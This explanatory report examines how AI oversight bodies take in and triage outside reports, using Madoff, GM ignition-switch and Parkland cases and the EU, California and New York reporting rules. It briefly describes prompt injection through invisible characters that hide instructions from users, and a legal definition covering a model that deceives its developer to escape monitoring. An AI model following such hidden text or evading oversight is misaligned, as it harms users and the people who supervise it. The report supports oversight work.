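# How AI oversight bodies should receive and triage reports from outside users and researchers

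## What outside reports are and how an oversight body handles one

An outside report is an account of dangerous or unintended behaviour in an AI model, written by someone who does not work for the model's developer. The writer may be a customer who got harmful advice from a chatbot, an academic who measured how often a model goes wrong, or a specialist who set out to break a model's safeguards. Some reports go to the developer, some appear on social media, and others go to an oversight body. An oversight body is a public authority that supervises AI developers or collects information on AI risks, whether or not it can impose penalties.

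AI oversight bodies are new to handling outside reports. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report the most serious kinds of incident, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, grew out of a request from the state's governor. It argues that governments need such channels to learn about harm after a model's release, because no safety policy prevents every serious harm.

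### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts before building a shared form for reports about AI. Their broadest term is *flaw*, meaning a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred. For example, a content filter has a flaw if it sometimes lets harmful text through.

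An *incident* is an event in which an AI system has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient who takes it ends up in hospital, that is an incident. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The same chatbot is a hazard if it gives the wrong dose whenever someone asks in a particular language, even if nobody has acted on the answer yet.

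*Vulnerability* is harder to separate from hazard. Longpre and colleagues define the two words the same way, but note that safety engineers use "hazard" while security professionals use "vulnerability". In practice, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Microsoft in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. Certain characters are invisible on a screen but a language model still processes them, so an attacker could hide instructions in harmless-looking text and change the model's response. Microsoft engineers fixed this by writing code that strips those characters from users' requests.

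These distinctions determine who should handle a report and how. A vulnerability should go to security staff, who will usually want to keep it confidential until a fix exists. After an incident, the people affected may need urgent help, and evidence may need to be preserved. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed therefore opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers about harm and intent determine which questions appear next. A yes on abuse material stops the submission and shows guidance on where to report it, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime.

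The law adds its own, narrower categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" to include certain deaths and injuries and harm from a catastrophe. It also includes one situation in which nobody has to be hurt, where a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same definition.

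The wrong-dose chatbot fits none of these definitions while it is only a hazard. Once a patient is in hospital, it could count as a serious incident in Europe if the Act covers that chatbot. It still wouldn't be a catastrophe in New York, where the definition requires more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. An oversight body that accepts only reports fitting its statutory definition will reject most of the problems outsiders are likely to notice.

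### Three kinds of outside reporter

Ordinary users see what a model does in real use. They have the whole conversation, and they know what happened afterwards, which the developer usually does not. But they tend to lack technical detail. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. To fix a problem, a developer needs to know which of these the person was using, and often where the person was, since local law may matter. A user may know only the name on the screen, and can't easily tell whether a bad answer was a one-off.

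Independent researchers can partly settle that last point by putting the same question to a model hundreds of times, varying the wording, and trying it on competitors' models. But they cannot see the developer's logs, so they cannot tell how many users encountered the problem, and the developer may update the model during their tests. Many also do not know where to send their findings. Longpre and colleagues found that some AI researchers were unaware of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that even fewer knew of the public bodies that coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities.

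Red-teamers probe a model to find harmful or unintended behaviour. Their reports are often the easiest to verify, since they can usually supply the exact steps that produced the result. But an attack that took a specialist a week to devise is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will be harmed. Red-teamers also run the greatest legal risk of the three, because their methods may break a developer's terms of use, and independent testers seldom have a lawyer to ask beforehand.

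### Reports that developers owe by law

A developer that reports on its own model has a deadline, and it has the logs, engineers and legal department that outsiders lack.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents |
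| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours from determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European deadlines come from the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, and the Californian deadlines come from the legal database Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53. The source for New York is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the "reasonable belief" standard among the main differences between the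 two state laws.

Article 73 will probably have little practical effect for some time. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. General-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task and go into many products, come under a separate code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must also watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report.

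Outside reports do not have the same legal standing as reports from developers and providers. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public, and the RAISE Act makes the same distinction. In Europe, Article 73 gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives the provider's notification, but a report from an outsider does not start the seven-day period.

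An outside report might, however, start the developer's reporting deadline. The European deadlines run from the day a provider "becomes aware" of a serious incident, and the New York deadline can run from the moment a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A well-documented message from a researcher could supply those facts. Outsiders who write to both the developer and the oversight body may therefore achieve more than those who write only to the oversight body, and a dated copy of the message would help show when the developer knew.

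### Why developers' own monitoring is not enough

Large developers watch their models closely, but the models handle more text than any human team could read. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated checks: fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones that re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of stored logs.

The best available figure on what automated monitoring misses comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied Microsoft's internal records of failures in its cloud services. They gathered hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) between June 2020 and February 2024, and an equal number from other cloud services. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. The researchers attribute the gap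 partly to immaturity, since nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools designed for other kinds of service.

The figure does not show what share of incidents outsiders reported, because "people" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, and the study does not separate them. All the data come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitoring may well have improved since. Most of the incidents were also of a kind that an AI oversight body would never deal with. In a set of severe cases that the researchers examined in detail, about half were slow or unavailable services and over a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a model, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned.

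Even so, the result is informative, because a crashed service is about the easiest failure for a machine to detect. A chatbot that gives fluent but wrong medical advice produces no error message. Chen and colleagues note that users are often the ones who identify and report invalid output.

There are other reasons to expect gaps. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of trouble may be scattered across a developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build products on the model, so no single organisation sees them all. Some harms are spread so thinly that only the people affected can report them. Longpre and colleagues add that developers cannot anticipate every setting in which people will use a model, and that a developer who learns of a flaw may have competitive reasons not to tell rivals whose models share it. Better monitoring would narrow the technical gaps but would not remove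 the incentive to keep quiet.

### From receipt to answer

Suppose a researcher tells an oversight body that invisible characters on a web page can make a popular chatbot follow instructions its user never sees. The body handles this report in six stages.

*Receipt.* Staff record and date the report and send an acknowledgement. They should also check at this stage for material that is illegal to hold.

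In the first ranking, or triage, someone decides how soon the report needs attention and who should handle it. Here, the possibility of deliberate misuse suggests that a security specialist should see it soon. Reports from people are somewhat harder to direct than automated alerts. At Microsoft, 9.3% of the alerts that monitors raised went to the wrong team first, while 14.3% of the generative-AI incidents that people detected had to change teams. One reason is that automated alerts have the faulty service's name in their titles.

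To check a report, the specialist tries to reproduce the behaviour and find its cause. Reproducing it may require only an ordinary account with the chatbot. Finding the cause is harder, because faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a programming error and misuse can all produce the same strange output, and the developer has the records that would distinguish them.

*Notification.* The body tells the people who can fix the problem and, where necessary, the people it endangers. Other companies' chatbots may well read invisible characters too, so telling only one developer would leave the others exposed.

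*Action.* The next step depends on the body's legal powers, and some bodies can compel providers to act. Once a provider has reported a serious incident under Article 73, it must investigate, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the national market surveillance authority. It must also inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the incident's causes.

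Other bodies can only advise or pass on information. The reporting section of SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services review reports and forward them to other parts of government, but gives it no power to order a change to a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the state's attorney general handles penalties. A body in this position has to rely on persuasion, so the checking stage matters more, because a developer can ignore an unverified complaint more easily than a demonstration that its chatbot obeys hidden text.

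Finally, the body tells the reporter what it found and did, since people who hear nothing back have little reason to report again. Neither California's law nor New York's requires this in its reporting provisions. Both instead provide for an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A researcher would struggle to recognise a particular case in such a report.

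### The two errors

At each stage the body can dismiss a true warning or spend staff time on a false one. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's requests fail within an hour. A lower threshold would catch more real failures but also produce more false alarms.

A report is worth checking if the probability that it is true is greater than the cost of the check divided by the loss the check would prevent if the report is true. If a check costs $2,000 in staff time and could prevent $1 million of harm, the body should look into any report with more than a 0.2% chance of being true. Just above that threshold, the checks would still pay for themselves even if nearly 500 came to nothing for each one that succeeded.

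That calculation assumes someone is always free to check reports. When no one is, each false report also delays the true ones behind it, so the real value of *C* rises with the length of the queue. Chen and colleagues describe this delay among Microsoft's engineers. How much delay false reports cause depends on how common they are. At Microsoft, 6.6% of the generative-AI incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors. An oversight body should not count on a rate this low, because Microsoft's reporters were engineers and customers of a cloud service, while a public portal is open to anyone.

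Wasting time on false reports is also a more visible error than dismissing a true one. The lost hours show up in the body's own records within weeks, while a dismissed warning may come to light only after someone has been hurt. A manager who judges the system by its workload will therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

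## How regulators missed warnings they had received

In three well-documented American cases, outsiders warned a public authority in time and the harm happened anyway. Two of them, a financial fraud and a defect in cars, led to official investigations that traced individual reports from one employee to the next and show where staff lost each one. In the third, staff on the FBI's tip line took a call warning of the harm but did not pass it on.

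### Madoff and the Securities and Exchange Commission

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays existing investors with money from new ones. He confessed in December 2008. By then, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, had been receiving complaints about his business for 16 years.

David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general (an internal watchdog), spent eight months finding out what had happened to the warnings about Bernard Madoff. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people for the 477-page *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009). Kotz told a Senate committee that the agency had received six substantive complaints, two of them in more than one version (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009).

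| Received | Complaint | Inquiry that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A company was selling "100%" safe investments, and placed all the money through Madoff | Investigation of the company; examination of Madoff |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos's analysis of why Madoff's returns were impossible | Investigation, after the 2005 version |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff made the trades he claimed | Examination |
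| April 2004 | Internal emails at another firm, which SEC staff came across, raised the same doubt | Examination |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor had withdrawn over $5 million out of suspicion | None of its own |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff mixed a client's money with his own and kept two sets of records | None of its own |

Markopolos, an investment analyst, wrote the most detailed of these. His 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He needed no inside information to make his case. He argued that nobody could earn the steady gains Madoff claimed from trading shares and options (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price), and that Madoff could not be trading options in the volumes he described. One of the emails from 2004 said, on the second point,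 that the options exchange did not handle enough contracts to cover Madoff's claims, and that it was inconceivable he could find anyone to take the other side of private trades.

The SEC conducted two investigations and three examinations of Madoff without completing the obvious check, which was to ask someone else whether his trades existed. In 1992, examiners got the Depository Trust Company's records of shareholdings from Madoff instead of from the company. In one of the later examinations, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but didn't send it, because the reply would take too long to review. In the other later examination, an assistant director contacted a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades, and it replied that his account showed no activity for the period. The assistant director did not follow this up, and the examiners testified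 that they never saw the reply.

Those two examinations were nearly identical and ran at the same time in different offices. Neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned that he had already handed over the information it wanted.

The SEC also handled Markopolos's complaint poorly. In testimony that the SEC later published, a staff attorney said nobody had told her why she got the case, though her supervisor knew she had time. The staff doubted the complaint almost at once and turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. They spent most of their effort on side questions, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They asked the industry body whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps.

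The SEC opened no inquiry after the first two versions of Markopolos's complaint, so those failed at triage. But four of the six complaints eventually led to an inquiry, and the SEC failed when it checked those, after someone had already decided that they deserved attention.

Kotz found no evidence that personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the work. Examiners accepted Madoff's explanations partly because they were inexperienced and did not understand his trading well enough to recognise an impossible answer. Both examinations concentrated on front-running, the practice of trading ahead of customers' orders, so contradictions about anything else seemed irrelevant. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that one team even feared legal liability if it contacted the funds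 that were sending Madoff their clients' money. Madoff's status probably influenced the examiners too. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby summarised Kotz's investigation as showing that staff gave Madoff more deference than the people who reported him.

Madoff also used the failed checks to reassure hesitant investors, telling them that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz concluded that this encouraged more people to invest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*, Markopolos testified that the SEC could have stopped the fraud in 2000 at under $7 billion, rather than the eventual $50 billion in potential losses. That is his own estimate, but it is hard to dispute that stopping the fraud earlier would have reduced the losses.

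### What the SEC changed

The consultants found that the examinations office had no formal procedure for handling tips when the complaints about Madoff arrived. The office accepted all 37 of their recommendations. These required it to record every tip in a collection system, assess each one within 30 days and begin any examination within 60 days of receiving the tip. Examiners also had to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party.

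Kotz wanted the record to show why staff had or had not acted on each tip, and who had decided. He was also considering a rule that someone experienced in the subject must read a tip before the enforcement division drops it. Under such a rule, an options specialist would have had to sign off on ignoring Markopolos in 2000 and 2001.

The SEC now has a central system for tips, complaints and referrals (cases that other organisations pass on). It received a record 53,753 in the fiscal year to September 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to the agency's announcement, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The total shows that people use the system, partly because the SEC pays for some tips, but it is not evidence that staff now judge tips any better.

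### General Motors and the car safety regulator

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position while driving, even from a knee pressing against the key ring. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015 GM had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

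The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require carmakers to recall defective vehicles, had descriptions of the fault as early as 2003. The Office of Inspector General at NHTSA's parent agency, the Department of Transportation (DOT), reconstructed the history in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

NHTSA missed some of the warnings because its contractors or GM had filed them under the wrong categories. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under "unknown or other" and under headlight switches. In the reports it had to send NHTSA, GM filed one employee's account of the ignition fault under engine cooling, another's under electrical problems, and a service bulletin about it under steering.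 A database search for ignition faults would have missed all four.

Some of the other complaints were specific enough to use, though the rest were too vague. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. She wrote that a service manager had switched the car off with his knee, and she called this "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

In early 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash found a link between the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch and its air bags that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had missed. The trooper noticed that the ignition had been in the "accessory" position, which would have kept the air bags from opening. The trooper also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching themselves off. NHTSA received the trooper's report that June. Two employees read it, but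 neither recorded the link. NHTSA's crash investigators had also suggested the link in a separate report. They said they sent it to the defects office in April, but the defects office told auditors that its staff did not review it.

The air bag problem still reached a formal proposal in September 2007, when a screener, one of the staff who look for patterns in complaints, proposed an investigation and cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel of managers and staff turned it down in November without recording why. Staff later said that the panel had misunderstood the technology. It believed the air bags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. The panel asked for someone to keep watching the issue, and the job went to the same screener. Nobody took it over when the screener left in 2008.

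The next chance came in February 2010, when two employees read the findings on another Cobalt crash. One did not report them because screening was not his job. The other told auditors he would have noted problems only in his specialities of engines, power trains and speed control.

Later that year NHTSA introduced the screening system that the audit is best known for describing. One employee read every complaint and decided which ones to send to eight advanced screeners. In 2014 he received about 330 complaints per working day. He spent half his time on other duties, so even in an eight-hour day he would have had less than 45 seconds for each. He relied on experience, without formal guidance, and forwarded about 10% of complaints.

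Complaints about the GM cars were less likely than average to get past the first reader. In 2013 NHTSA began requiring advanced screeners to record their reasons for closing a complaint. Between then and the recall, it received 926 complaints about the affected models, and the first reader passed 27 (3%) to the advanced screeners. Eleven of the 27 mentioned front air bags that had failed to open. The advanced screeners closed all 11, recording reasons such as "minimal hazard". Three of the people who handled air bag cases had no training in air bags.

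Workload explains only part of the failure. The single-reader system did not exist in 2007, when the best evidence arrived and a panel was considering the case. More staff would have helped with the later complaints, but the panel needed someone who knew when an air bag should open.

A smaller failure began in 2012, when GM started sending most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's analysis program could not read. Thirteen field reports that may have described the switch defect arrived after the change. Staff reviewed only one of them before the recall and did not notice the gap until afterwards.

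Managers also preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall. One manager feared that repeated investigations without a recall would damage the agency's credibility with manufacturers. Screeners learned from this preference which defects not to propose for investigation, and one left out a defect that made bonnets fly open on the road because earlier proposals about bonnet latches had been unsuccessful.

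### Whether NHTSA fixed the faults

The auditors made 17 recommendations, including better guidance for people who complain and a quality check on screening. NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, agreed with the recommendations and said changes were already under way, including new training and standards for reviewing complaints, according to Consumerist's *Another Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Hold Automakers Responsible For Defects* (2015).

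NHTSA's earlier record was a reason for caution. In 2011 the same auditors had recommended that it assess how many staff its defects office needed and what skills they should have. NHTSA did not deliver that assessment until April 2015. In the meantime, complaints had risen from 209 to 329 per working day.

In February 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General published *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation*, a follow-up on the 2011 recommendations. It reported that NHTSA had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out. These findings are ten years old and may not describe the agency today, but they suggest that an agency's acceptance of a recommendation is weak evidence that it has fixed the problem. The same caution applies to the SEC's acceptance of all 37 recommendations.

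### The Parkland call

On 5 January 2018, someone close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. The caller described his guns, his desire to kill people, his erratic behaviour and his disturbing posts online, and warned that he might attack a school. The FBI later said that under its protocols, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office, but they did not. On 14 February, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and police charged Cruz.

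The FBI already had a report about the same name. MPR News' *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect* (2018) recounts that someone had told the bureau the year before about a YouTube comment in which a "Nikolas Cruz" said he would become a school shooter. Agents looked into it but could not determine who had written the comment. The January caller knew who Cruz was and could have given agents the identity they lacked.

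Unlike the SEC's examinations office, the FBI had the right written procedure, but the people answering the calls did not follow it, and nothing later in the process caught the mistake. WHYY's *FBI received tip on Florida suspect but did not investigate* (2018) reports that the Attorney General ordered a review of the Justice Department's processes.

### Which causes apply to AI

Lack of expertise is the cause most likely to recur. A reader who does not know that language models process invisible characters may think a report about hidden instructions is nonsense, much as NHTSA's panel misread the air bag failures. The SEC's experience suggests that an expert should be present when staff decide whether to drop a report, because by the time a team writes questions for the company, it may already be investigating the wrong thing.

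An AI oversight body may find it even harder than NHTSA to keep related reports together. Five reports of one flaw could arrive under the names of five products built on the same model. Staff would need to search the text of the reports and not rely only on a fixed list of categories, because the person who files the first report of a new problem has to guess which category it belongs in.

An oversight body risks deferring to the company because it will often have to ask the developer for an explanation, as the SEC asked Madoff. But while SEC staff could not observe Madoff's trades, anyone with an account can often test whether a chatbot still does what a report describes. An oversight body that forwards a complaint to the developer without trying this test would be repeating the SEC's error, and would have less excuse for it.

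The need for a second reader does not depend on the technology. A new oversight body may well begin with one or two people reading every report, which is how NHTSA's system worked. Managers' preference for cases they expect to win could also carry over, particularly if the new body cannot issue orders and so relies on its reputation.

Other features of these cases fit AI less well. Madoff was a criminal who lied to SEC examiners for years. A developer may play down a flaw or be slow to disclose it, but most reports will concern behaviour that the developer did not intend and would like to fix. An oversight body that treated every developer as a suspect would waste their cooperation.

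The SEC and NHTSA also had strong legal powers and failed to use them. Three NHTSA screeners did not know that their division could demand information from manufacturers before opening an investigation. Training would solve that problem at NHTSA, but it would do little for a body that can only review reports and pass them on, like California's Office of Emergency Services.

A 2005 Cobalt still had the same switch in 2014, so the evidence accumulated for a decade. But a developer can alter an AI model overnight. Some flaws can therefore be fixed much faster than a defect in a car, but an oversight body that waits months to check a report may find that the behaviour has gone and have no way to tell whether the report was true.

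### The problem of hindsight

These warnings are famous because disaster followed. Kotz's team knew Madoff was guilty and could search for every email that contained his name. Nobody has run the same search on a large number of honest fund managers to see how many alarming complaints they attract. The value of a warning depends on how much more often such warnings are made about real dangers than about harmless cases, and an inquiry into a disaster provides evidence only about the real dangers.

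Many reports certainly lead nowhere. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 and closed 1,095 matters without bringing one, a figure it had never disclosed before. Even if every action had come from a different tip that year, more than 99% of the tips would have led to no action. This comparison is rough because cases take years and many don't begin with a tip. The FBI's tip line received an average of 2,101 calls a day in 2017, or about 767,000 over the year. It is unknown how many of the reports these agencies set aside were harmless.

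The SEC cannot be excused on the grounds that Madoff's fraud was obvious only in hindsight, because some people reached the right conclusion at the time. The examiners who found the internal emails in 2004 thought they showed "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all". Private firms with no power to demand documents saw the same warning signs and decided against investing. Checking whether Madoff was trading would also have taken little work, given how much money could be lost.

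NHTSA has a better defence. At the 2007 panel, its air bag investigator argued that complaints about air bags failing to open were about as common for the Cobalt and Ion as for similar cars. When a screener suggested reopening the question in 2010, the complaint rate was falling. In a 2011 comparison of 22 models with possible air bag problems, the Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths, so an agency acting on those figures alone would also have had to look at several other cars. The stronger criticism is that NHTSA's staff had the trooper's report before the panel met, and it identified a cause that the statistics could not reveal.

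NHTSA also seems to have been too cautious about opening investigations. About 70% of those it opened in 2011 and 2012 ended in a recall. Quick checks are worth making even on unlikely reports, so a rate this high usually means that the threshold is too strict. The figure may exaggerate the problem, because screeners did much of the investigating before a case officially opened. But in 2013 NHTSA declined to investigate 32 of 56 proposals about cars and other light vehicles, and it had no documented reason for 18 of those refusals, so nobody can now tell how many were mistakes.

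An oversight body could estimate how often it dismisses true warnings by having a second person reread a random sample of the reports it has set aside. If the second reader checks 300 and finds no mistakes, the body can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For NHTSA, which set aside roughly 70,000 complaints in 2014, a 1% error rate would still mean about 700 missed warnings.

The second reader also needs to know why the first one closed each report. The auditors found no justification on file for about 57% of the complaints they reviewed from the last quarter of 2013 that NHTSA's advanced screeners had closed, although the agency had begun to require one that year. Screeners said that writing the justifications took too long.

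## Which reporting channels are open to users and researchers

Harry Markopolos could take his warnings to the SEC, and the owner of the Chevrolet Cobalt could take theirs to NHTSA. Both agencies accepted complaints from anyone and had the power to investigate them. But someone with evidence about an AI model may find that the obvious channel is closed to outsiders or does not accept their kind of evidence.

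| Channel | Who may report | About what | Anonymously? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU complaints tool | Anyone | Breaches of the AI Act by certain AI systems, except breaches of the rules for model providers | No | European AI Office |
| EU channel for downstream providers | Companies that build products on a general-purpose model | Breaches of the rules for model providers | No | European AI Office |
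| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Breaches of the rules for models or systems | Yes | European AI Office |
| EU national authorities | Anyone | Breaches of the AI Act, mainly by systems that the AI Office does not supervise | Depends on the country | The national market surveillance authority |
| California's SB 53 portal | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Confidential; the law does not require a name | Office of Emergency Services |
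| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Reporters choose how much to reveal | The Commission, which shares reports with other law enforcers |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Software vulnerabilities, including some in AI | Reporters can keep their names from the company | A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University |
| China's generative AI rules | Users | Services that break the rules | Not specified | The relevant authorities |

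### The European AI Office's three tools

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, runs three separate tools for reporting breaches of the EU AI Act. Which one a person can use depends on the distinction between a general-purpose AI model and an AI system, which most users have no reason to know. A model is the trained program that generates text, images or code, while a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot with its website, settings and filters. The Act has separate rules for each, and Articles 53 to 55 set out the main duties of model providers.

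Any person or organisation can use the complaints tool to report that an AI system breaks the Act. The form asks for the country where the incident happened and a detailed description, and it accepts any official EU language. The European Commission says complainants must identify themselves. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. The office may pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents.

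The tool covers only systems that the AI Office alone supervises. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, the AI Office supervises a system if one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Instagram or Google Search. There are exceptions, including critical infrastructure, and national authorities handle everything else. A complaint about a small firm's medical chatbot would therefore go to a national authority, even if the fault lay in a model the firm had licensed from OpenAI.

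The complaints tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The AI Office has a separate channel for those, open only to "downstream providers", meaning companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists the duties this channel covers, including technical documentation, copyright policy, serious-incident reports and cybersecurity. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, which are harms that could spread widely across the EU. A company that complains must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged breach.

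Such a company has reason to hesitate because it must give its name and may depend on the provider it is accusing. PPC Land points out that the provider can see the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing it.

Only the whistleblower tool allows anonymity. Its secure inbox lets people follow the progress of a report and answer questions without revealing who they are, according to the European Commission. The tool covers breaches of the rules for models as well as systems, according to guidance from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. But users must have a professional connection to the provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. A red-teamer hired as a contractor could probably use the tool, but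 a researcher who only bought a share in the provider probably could not, because EU whistleblower law concerns information that people acquire through work.

### Whom the tools leave out

Suppose an academic tests a leading model and finds that its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons fail far more often than its developer claims. This is evidence that the developer has not met its duty under Article 55 to control systemic risks, but the academic cannot report it through any of the three tools. The complaints tool excludes Article 55, the downstream channel requires a product built on the model, and the whistleblower tool requires a professional link to the developer.

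A customer who has a single disturbing conversation with the same developer's chatbot can use the complaints tool, because the AI Office supervises the chatbot when the same company made both it and the model. The customer must still allege a breach of the Act. A chatbot that conceals that it is an AI, or manipulates someone into serious harm, might qualify, but a dangerously wrong answer is not necessarily a breach. The academic has much stronger evidence but no formal way to complain.

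Researchers are users too, so the academic could try to describe the problem as a fault in the chatbot. That works only if the chatbot also breaks one of the rules for systems. The academic could also try to persuade a downstream company to complain, but the company would then face the risks of accusing its supplier. The academic can also write to the developer. If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice, it must offer outsiders a clear way to report problems.

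The gap originates in Article 89, which gives only downstream companies a right to complain about model providers. This limit makes some sense because these companies are entitled to documents from the model's provider and can tell when they are missing. It makes less sense for systemic risks, where an independent tester may know more than a company that uses the model to write advertisements. The same article lets the AI Office take the steps it needs to monitor model providers, so the Office could probably read an outsider's evidence without a change in the law. But outsiders have no form for submitting evidence, and they get no reference number or promise of a reply.

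### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

An academic's best formal route may be through the AI Act's scientific panel, whose independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

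Outsiders cannot submit an alert themselves, but they can look for a member of the scientific panel who might. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It publishes their names and biographies, so a researcher can look for one who works on the problem. Members may decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel can also hold hearings to gather evidence if at least three members request one and the chair agrees. Because the Commission must publish a hearing's conclusions, a hearing is a poor place to describe a vulnerability that others could exploit.

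An alert then needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). With 60 members, that means 31, however many vote. The panel's rules may provide for a silence procedure, which would make this number easier to reach by counting members who do not object as agreeing. Under the regulation, members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

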